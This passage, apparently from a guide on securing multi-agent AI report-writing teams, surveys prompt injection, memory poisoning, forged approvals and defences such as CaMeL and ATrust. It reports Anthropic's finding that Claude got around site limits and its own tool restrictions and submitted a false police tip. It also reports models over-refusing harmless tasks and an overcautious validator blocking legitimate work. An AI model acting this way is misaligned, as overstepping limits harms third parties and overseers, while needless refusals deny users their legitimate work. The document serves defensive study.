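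The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until the methods mature. A report on school starting times from public sources would qualify, but not one that draws on pupils' medical records, however carefully the designer set the permissions.

### Permissions for each role

Applied to a team that writes reports from web sources, least privilege and separate roles lead to something like this:

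| Role | May read | May write | May trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Its assignment, search results, public web pages | Its own notes | Searches and page downloads |
| Writer | The request, the outline, the notes, stored copies of the cited pages | The draft | A request to the orchestrator for more research |
| Critic | The draft, the notes, stored copies of the cited pages | A list of objections | Calculations in a workspace with no network access |
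| Orchestrator | The request, the notes, the draft, the objections | Assignments | Other agents, within a fixed budget |
| Publishing step | The final text and the record of a person's approval | The published report | Publication of that exact text |

The researcher reads the most untrusted text, so it should have the least power to act. Its web tool should only download pages, not submit forms, log in, pay or send messages. The researcher also shouldn't hold confidential files. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can use its tools to leak data unnoticed, and even a download request can carry data to someone else's server. If a report needs both private documents and the web, one researcher can read the documents without network access while another searches the web without the documents.

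A researcher agent that can't submit forms can't search the many public databases whose search box works as a form. The agencies' remedy is a list of approved tools, so a designer could add a separate tool for each database the researcher needs.

The writer and critic read stored copies of the sources, so neither needs access to the live web. The copies also ensure that they read the same version as the researcher, even if the page has since changed. A critic that judges only the argument, like the one in Waites's system, doesn't need the copies.

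Critics in this arrangement can list objections but cannot edit the draft. A critic's rewrite would reach the reader unchecked unless the system added another critic. The rule also guards against injected text. If a source page misleads a critic, the writer can reject the resulting bad objection, whereas if the critic could edit, the page's author might be able to change the report. A separate list of objections also preserves a record of what the critic objected to and what the writer did about it.

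To direct an open-ended search, the orchestrator has to respond to what the researchers find. This is safe if the findings can change what it asks for but not which kinds of action are available. A surprising note about Merrowby could lead it to order another search, but it should have no way to give the researcher a login, raise its own budget or send the report to a newspaper.

The publishing step can be ordinary code that publishes a text only after checking that a person has approved that exact version. Such code won't follow instructions written on a web page, though it could still have bugs.

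### Notes as data, with their origin attached

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but its output can still mislead the next agent. The receiving agent should therefore use notes from other agents as information and never follow them as instructions. In practice, its instructions come from the developer and orchestrator, while notes and quotations arrive in separate, marked fields. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt for this purpose. They also recommend that agents consider how far to trust each source of data.

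The writer needs the source to take that into account. The agencies want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, and logs to record which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. The Merrowby comment has the same web address as the town's findings, so the note should also identify the speaker: "comment by a resident, unconfirmed".

A simple rule can then carry the right level of trust through each hand-off:

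trust in a note = the lowest trust in anything that went into it

Suppose a designer assigns level 0 to text that anyone could have posted, 1 to text from an identified publisher and 2 to a claim that someone has checked independently. The town's account of its trial gets 1 and the comment gets 0. A note that mixes them gets 0, and only a check can raise that level, however well the researcher rewrites the note. Two separate notes preserve the difference, so the rule also gives the designer a reason to keep notes short and specific.

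The system has to track individual claims and apply this rule to each one. The rule would be useless if applied to whole drafts, because almost any draft contains something from an untrusted page and would get 0.

Provenance also helps correct errors. If someone discovers that the comment is false, they can use the record to find every sentence that relied on it, instead of rechecking the whole report. The agents must not be able to alter this record. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent with broad access installs a security update as asked but also deletes the firewall's logs, because the same message included that instruction and the agent's permissions allowed it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

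### "Already verified"

When an agent describes a claim as "already verified", that description is itself a claim. The agent may be mistaken, may have checked an earlier wording, or may be repeating a phrase from a web page. The agencies describe a chain of agents in which one invents output under strain and later agents accept it as true. Models may also defer to a message that calls a claim verified, as the second agent in the small *Cross-Context Verification* pilot seemed to do.

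The system should keep verdicts in a separate record that only the checker can write to. When the writer or publishing step depends on whether a sentence has passed, ordinary code looks up the verdict. For each verdict, the record should contain the exact sentence, the passage it was compared with and the time of the check. If the writer later changes "212 pupils" to "pupils", the old verdict no longer applies.

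The agencies also recommend that agents prove their identity to one another cryptographically. This would stop an outsider from sending a false verdict in the critic's name. It wouldn't help with the Merrowby comment, because the note really did come from the researcher, and a signature doesn't show that a message is true.

### What may enter shared memory

A false statement in one note can affect one report, but in a shared memory it can affect every agent that reads the memory, including agents working on later reports. Chu describes how a page retrieved in a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing unusual to see at either time. In one attack Chu cites, researchers used ordinary queries to put false entries into agents' memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. The attack was on particular test systems, so this rate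 doesn't predict how often memories are corrupted in normal use. Chu also found no benchmark among the surveyed papers that tests attacks lasting across sessions.

Each agent should therefore write only to its own part of the store. Jing and colleagues suggest that combining divided memory with separate privileges and monitoring of how messages spread may be more durable than filtering prompts alone. Notes from the web can expire when the report is finished. Anything kept longer, such as "Merrowby's school data are reliable", should be checked first and stored with its source. The store should also keep earlier versions, because undoing the damage is much harder once several agents have built on a bad entry.

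These limits also have a drawback, because researchers that can't write to a common store may repeat one another's searches. Letting each researcher read the others' notes but write only its own preserves most of the benefit, though researchers can still pick up one another's errors.

### Approval before anything leaves the system

A person can correct a bad draft before it is used, but publishing it, emailing it or submitting a form may be impossible to undo. The agencies recommend human approval before actions that have a high impact or where an error would have serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions these are. An agent that could classify its own action as harmless could skip the approval.

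The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Because models share errors, approvals from several agents add less protection than the same number of independent approvals would.

The person's approval can also become a formality. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and someone who must approve hundreds of small steps will probably stop reading them. In a writing team with narrow permissions, most steps need no approval because searches and drafts stay within the system. The person can then spend the time reviewing the finished report, its sources and any objections the writer rejected.

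### Claude on real websites

An agent can take unwanted action outside the system even if nobody attacks it. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company reported that Claude had done the following:

- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
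- got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the cases involved US federal, state and local agency websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the site's form to say it might have information about a killing. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learnt of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

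Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to what it calls persistence. When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. A researcher agent often meets similar obstacles, such as a paywall on the one study it needs. An instruction to find the study may then conflict with an instruction to respect the site's limits.

The police form is a different problem because the task itself invited the model to act on pages that nobody had chosen with care. A tool that could only download pages would have prevented the false tip, whatever the model decided to do. It would not by itself have prevented everything on Anthropic's list, because a permission works only as well as the software enforces it, and one of the workarounds got past the limits of a download tool.

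Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension was to last until the company could guarantee control of its agents. This is the strictest form of least privilege, and it suits evaluations that can run on copies of websites. A team that must find new sources needs some live access, but it can grant that access only to the researcher's download tool.

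## Can a reviewing model guard the boundary, or must permissions do it?

A designer can have a model review whatever passes between agents, or can rely on permissions in ordinary code, which allow certain actions and refuse all others. Permissions that limit an agent's tools can prevent an unwanted action like the false police tip, but they can't determine which comment on a town's website the agent should believe.

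The best argument for using a model is that it can take the task into account. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to send a friend the money in an account but keep enough for the electricity bill. The supplier's web page contains both the bill and a planted instruction. One filter rejected the whole page, which stopped the attack but also hid the bill of $156.90, so the agent guessed that the bill was $100 and sent too much. The paper's own filter, a model that judges what the task needs, removed the instruction and kept the bill, and the agent sent the right amount. A model can also handle pages and requests that the people writing the rules didn't foresee.

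The best argument for permissions is that they still hold after a page has fooled the model. A model's judgement fails some of the time, and an attacker can keep trying until it does. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that 99% is a failing grade in application security. If a filter misses 1% of planted messages and an attacker tries 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent.

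### Four agents and a forged approval

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested both kinds of guard in one system. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to a Researcher, then to a Validator that approves or rejects it, and then to an Executor that acts on an isolated database of 1,000 email records. The 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, each ran with three random seeds. All model calls used Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

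When the authorisation checks are on, the Executor acts only if a task passes two tests, neither of which uses a model. The approval must carry a signed, single-use token for that task, and a separate program must confirm that a written policy permits the action.

For the first attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval for every task. The test therefore shows what happens after a Validator is compromised, not how easily an attacker could compromise a real one. Every unsafe action went through when the checks were off. Turning them on stopped all of those actions and still let every safe task go ahead.

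In the second attack, the Validator worked normally, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The Validator approved no unsafe tasks, even without the authorisation checks. But it became overcautious, blocking 59% of legitimate tasks without the checks and 49% with them. The checks can't have caused this drop, because they can only stop tasks the Validator has already approved. The Validator's behaviour varied a lot between seeds, and the 95% interval for the 49% figure runs from 28% to 70%.

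Safin and colleagues then put a filter between the Researcher and the Validator. The filter is another call to the same model, which looks for claims that someone has already reviewed or approved the task, deletes them, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

| Result with the authorisation checks on | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Unsafe tasks that the Validator approved | 0% | 4.2% |
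| Unsafe tasks carried out | 0% | 0% |

The 4.2% is three of 72 attempts, and the authorisation checks stopped all three. Safin and colleagues suggest that the obvious forgery had made the Validator reject tasks wholesale. Once the filter removed the forgery, the Validator judged the tasks themselves and occasionally got one wrong. The filter saved a lot of legitimate work, but the system was safe only because the authorisation checks came afterwards.

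The forgery was also easy to spot. In a separate test, the filter classified every document, forged or clean, correctly and with complete confidence. A subtler forgery might get past both the filter and the Validator, but it wouldn't affect the policy check, which never reads the documents.

The policy check's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the main policy copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to score the tasks. The result shows that code can enforce a correct policy, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one. A second policy, a handwritten list of permitted actions and the data each may touch, worked equally well. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and in real use a list may block a harmless action or permit a dangerous one.

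### Who signed, who may approve and what is true

Safin and colleagues also tested the signature check and the policy check separately, with a single seed. The attacker held the Validator's key for signing approvals. The policy check alone blocked all the unsafe actions, while the signature check alone let them through as if there were no protection.

A valid signature shows that a key holder approved the action, so a compromised Validator with the key can validly sign a forbidden action. Signatures could still stop an attacker who lacks the key, and a single-use token could prevent someone from reusing an old approval, but the experiment didn't test either benefit.

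Even the right parties can be wrong about the facts when they approve something. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions, and the table applies them to the invented comment that education officials had confirmed the Merrowby trial.

| Question | What can settle it | In the Merrowby case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the origin authentic? | A signature | The note really came from the researcher |
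| Is the endorsement valid? | A policy listing who must approve | Both required critics approved this exact sentence |
| Is the claim true? | Evidence from outside the message | No official ever confirmed the trial |

Their own example is a request to reimburse a $100 expense. The payment tool accepts a proof of approval only if it concerns this exact claim and action, is recent enough, and carries the signatures that the policy requires. The authority cut measures how many signers an attacker must control to get a false claim through:

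κ = min |Q|

Q is any group of signers whose joint approval the policy accepts, and |Q| is the number of signers in it. For example, κ is 1 if one signature is enough, and 2 if the policy requires two out of three possible signers.

This protection assumes that each signer controls its own key and that honest signers never approve unsupported claims. Two critics running on the same model could both approve an unsupported claim even without an attacker, so requiring both signatures may add less protection than κ suggests.

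Zhu and colleagues gave four models invalid proofs of approval across 48 tasks and recorded whether each model still requested the action. The tool checked every proof before acting.

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are by design, because the tool refuses every invalid proof. The middle column shows how much the results would depend on the choice of model if a team relied on judgement alone. Work could continue after a refusal. In 257 cases, the models received the correct record after being refused, and each time they chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation.

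The tool could not stop false claims that carried valid proofs. In a separate test with Llama, every false claim went through when enough signers were compromised, and none did when too few were. Only Llama had passed the entry tests, which partly measured the behaviour under study, so this result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how other models would behave.

Proof of authority can also make a model more willing to act on a claim without helping it judge whether the claim is true. In an earlier test with 24 tasks, a signed delegation of authority made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points. Their willingness to act on true claims rose by similar amounts. The true and false claims had identical text, so the models could not tell them apart. When a later experiment showed only the sender's identity and not their authority,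 the effect was inconsistent, and Nemotron became less willing to act. All these tasks were synthetic, so they don't show how often such failures happen in working systems.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the wording of a message mattered more than its route. They found no large effect from sending an identical final message through different chains of agents. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the effect of the route differed by model. In one setting, changing the route reduced the share of false claims that led to action by 33 percentage points with GPT-5.4 but raised it by 7 points with Llama.

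### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from being followed as instructions. It extends an earlier proposal by Willison, who explains that it uses two models. A planner sees only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A reader handles the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an address. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before each action.

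Suppose a user asks an agent to send the finished report to the contact address on Merrowby's website. The planner writes three steps: open the page, extract the address, send the report. An instruction hidden on the page can't add a fourth step, because the planner never reads the page. It might still trick the model that does read the page into returning an attacker's address. The code records that the address came from an untrusted page, so a rule can make it refuse to send the report or ask the user first. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, such rules can block some unsafe actions even if an attack has corrupted the model's plan.

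Somebody has to write and update these rules, and the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge the familiar risk that users will tire of approving actions.

The protection also doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an orchestrator may copy text from one agent's results into its instructions to another. The second agent trusts its instructions, so it can end up following commands from a web page, even though each agent is secure by itself. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every hand-off separate channels for instructions and data, and code rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool's output. The advice to pass notes in marked fields has the same aim, but it relies on the receiving model to respect the marking.

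Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked teams running five models, on 949 tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The next table shows how much protection reduced task completion when nobody was attacking. The everyday tasks involved email, banking, travel and messaging, and the industrial ones involved managing equipment.

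| Model | Everyday tasks, unprotected | Everyday tasks, multi-CaMeL | Industrial tasks, unprotected | Industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

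GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points on everyday tasks and Fable 5 lost about as many on industrial ones, though Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop modest for the strongest models. Fable 5's everyday scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Excluding those tasks, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without protection, so in this test it completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL and was no safer. This result is the best support here for relying on a model's judgement. But the attacks came from a fixed collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every frontier model.

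Other tests of the original CaMeL found similar or larger costs:

- Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of the 48 attempts with its rules off and 18 with them on.
- In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the agent plan as it goes, completed 59 and let few attacks through.
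- Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

Much of the disadvantage comes from fixing the plan before anyone has seen the data. A planner can write alternative steps for some surprises, but it can't add a new step when a result makes one necessary. The design therefore suits open-ended research poorly. It works better for the last steps of a writing team's work, since approving and publishing a text happen in the same order every time.

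### Training a model to admit only what the task needs

ATrust, the filter that kept the electricity bill, takes the opposite approach. Zhang and Lu trained a small model of four billion parameters on 1,030 examples. At the start of a task, only the user's request counts as trusted. The filter then divides each tool result into pieces, admits those the task needs and drops the rest, whether harmful or merely irrelevant. It uses the admitted pieces to judge the next result. For example, it can recognise a verification code as relevant only if it has a record that the agent has just tried to log in.

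They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which web pages and emails often contain genuine instructions that the agent has to follow. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the agent. PIGuard is the filter that rejected the page with the bill.

| Protection | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
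| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL here because it did no useful work. ATrust let some attacks through, but the agent completed more tasks with it than without it, probably because the agent had less irrelevant text to process.

The filter's training mattered more than its size. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 3.6% of attacks succeeded against ATrust. When Zhang and Lu replaced their small trained filter with Qwen3-Coder, a model more than 100 times as large that was given instructions but no special training, 35.1% succeeded. A designer who only tells a strong model to filter out irrelevant text should not expect ATrust's results.

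ATrust was weaker against attackers who knew how it worked. Adding a sentence to the planted text saying it was trustworthy and useful raised the attacks' success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. The filter thus shares some of the weakness of an agent that believes a note marked "already verified". An automated search for better attacks raised the rate less, to 8.3%. Most of the agents in these tests ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may resist more attacks on their own.

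### A forbidden action and a false sentence

Garby and colleagues built a successor to CaMeL that lets the planner declare in advance which untrusted data an action may use. Using GPT-5.2 and with its rules always on, it completed 36 of 48 banking attempts. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file requested and the attacker had changed the file.

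The agent did what the user asked and broke no rule. To prevent the payment, it would have had to recognise the request as suspicious. The system could instead refuse every payment based on a file, but then it couldn't do the honest version of the task. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of any defence that tracks where data came from.

A team that writes reports is in this position with nearly every sentence, because the user has asked what the sources contain. None of the guards described here would reliably stop the false claim in the Merrowby comment:

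| Guard | What it can stop | How the false claim gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each role | A request to publish or send something | Reading the page and writing the sentence are both permitted |
| Separate channels for instructions and data | The comment's request to AI systems | "Confirmed by education officials" passes as data |
| A filter for relevance | The request, which the task does not need | The claim is about the very trial the user asked about |
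| Signatures | A note from an impostor | The researcher really did write the note |

A stricter permission would not solve this. If the writer could not use text from untrusted pages, it would lose most of the other evidence from the web along with the comment. A rule that admitted the town's own statements and excluded residents' comments would work better, but it would still let through a mistake by the town and exclude a resident's correction of it.

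False data can even influence what the team does next. Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker who can't add a step to a fixed plan can still steer the agent towards an alternative already in the plan. If the orchestrator's plan skips further checks once officials have confirmed a trial, a false confirmation is enough to make the team skip them.

This can also happen by accident. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw some agents fail to find the requested data and return data for a different period or machine instead. The plan had no step to check for this, so the team carried on. Even a perfectly secure system could pass on the figure of 42 minutes of sleep from the wrong trial in the same way.

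Code can guard actions because a designer can list the permitted ones in advance. For example, a rule can stop the researcher from submitting forms, whatever a page contains. Nobody can list all true statements in the same way, and banning a statement such as "Education officials have confirmed the result" would block it even when it was true and useful. Code can check a statement only when the system already has the facts needed to tell whether it is true, as when it recomputes a number from raw data.

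A model or a person has to judge other statements, even though critics miss many errors. To check the Merrowby comment, they would look for a statement from the education office itself. The publishing step can guarantee that a person approved the exact text, but not that the person noticed the false confirmation in it. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authenticated sources and permissions for each action with an independent check of the facts, but they haven't tested the combination.
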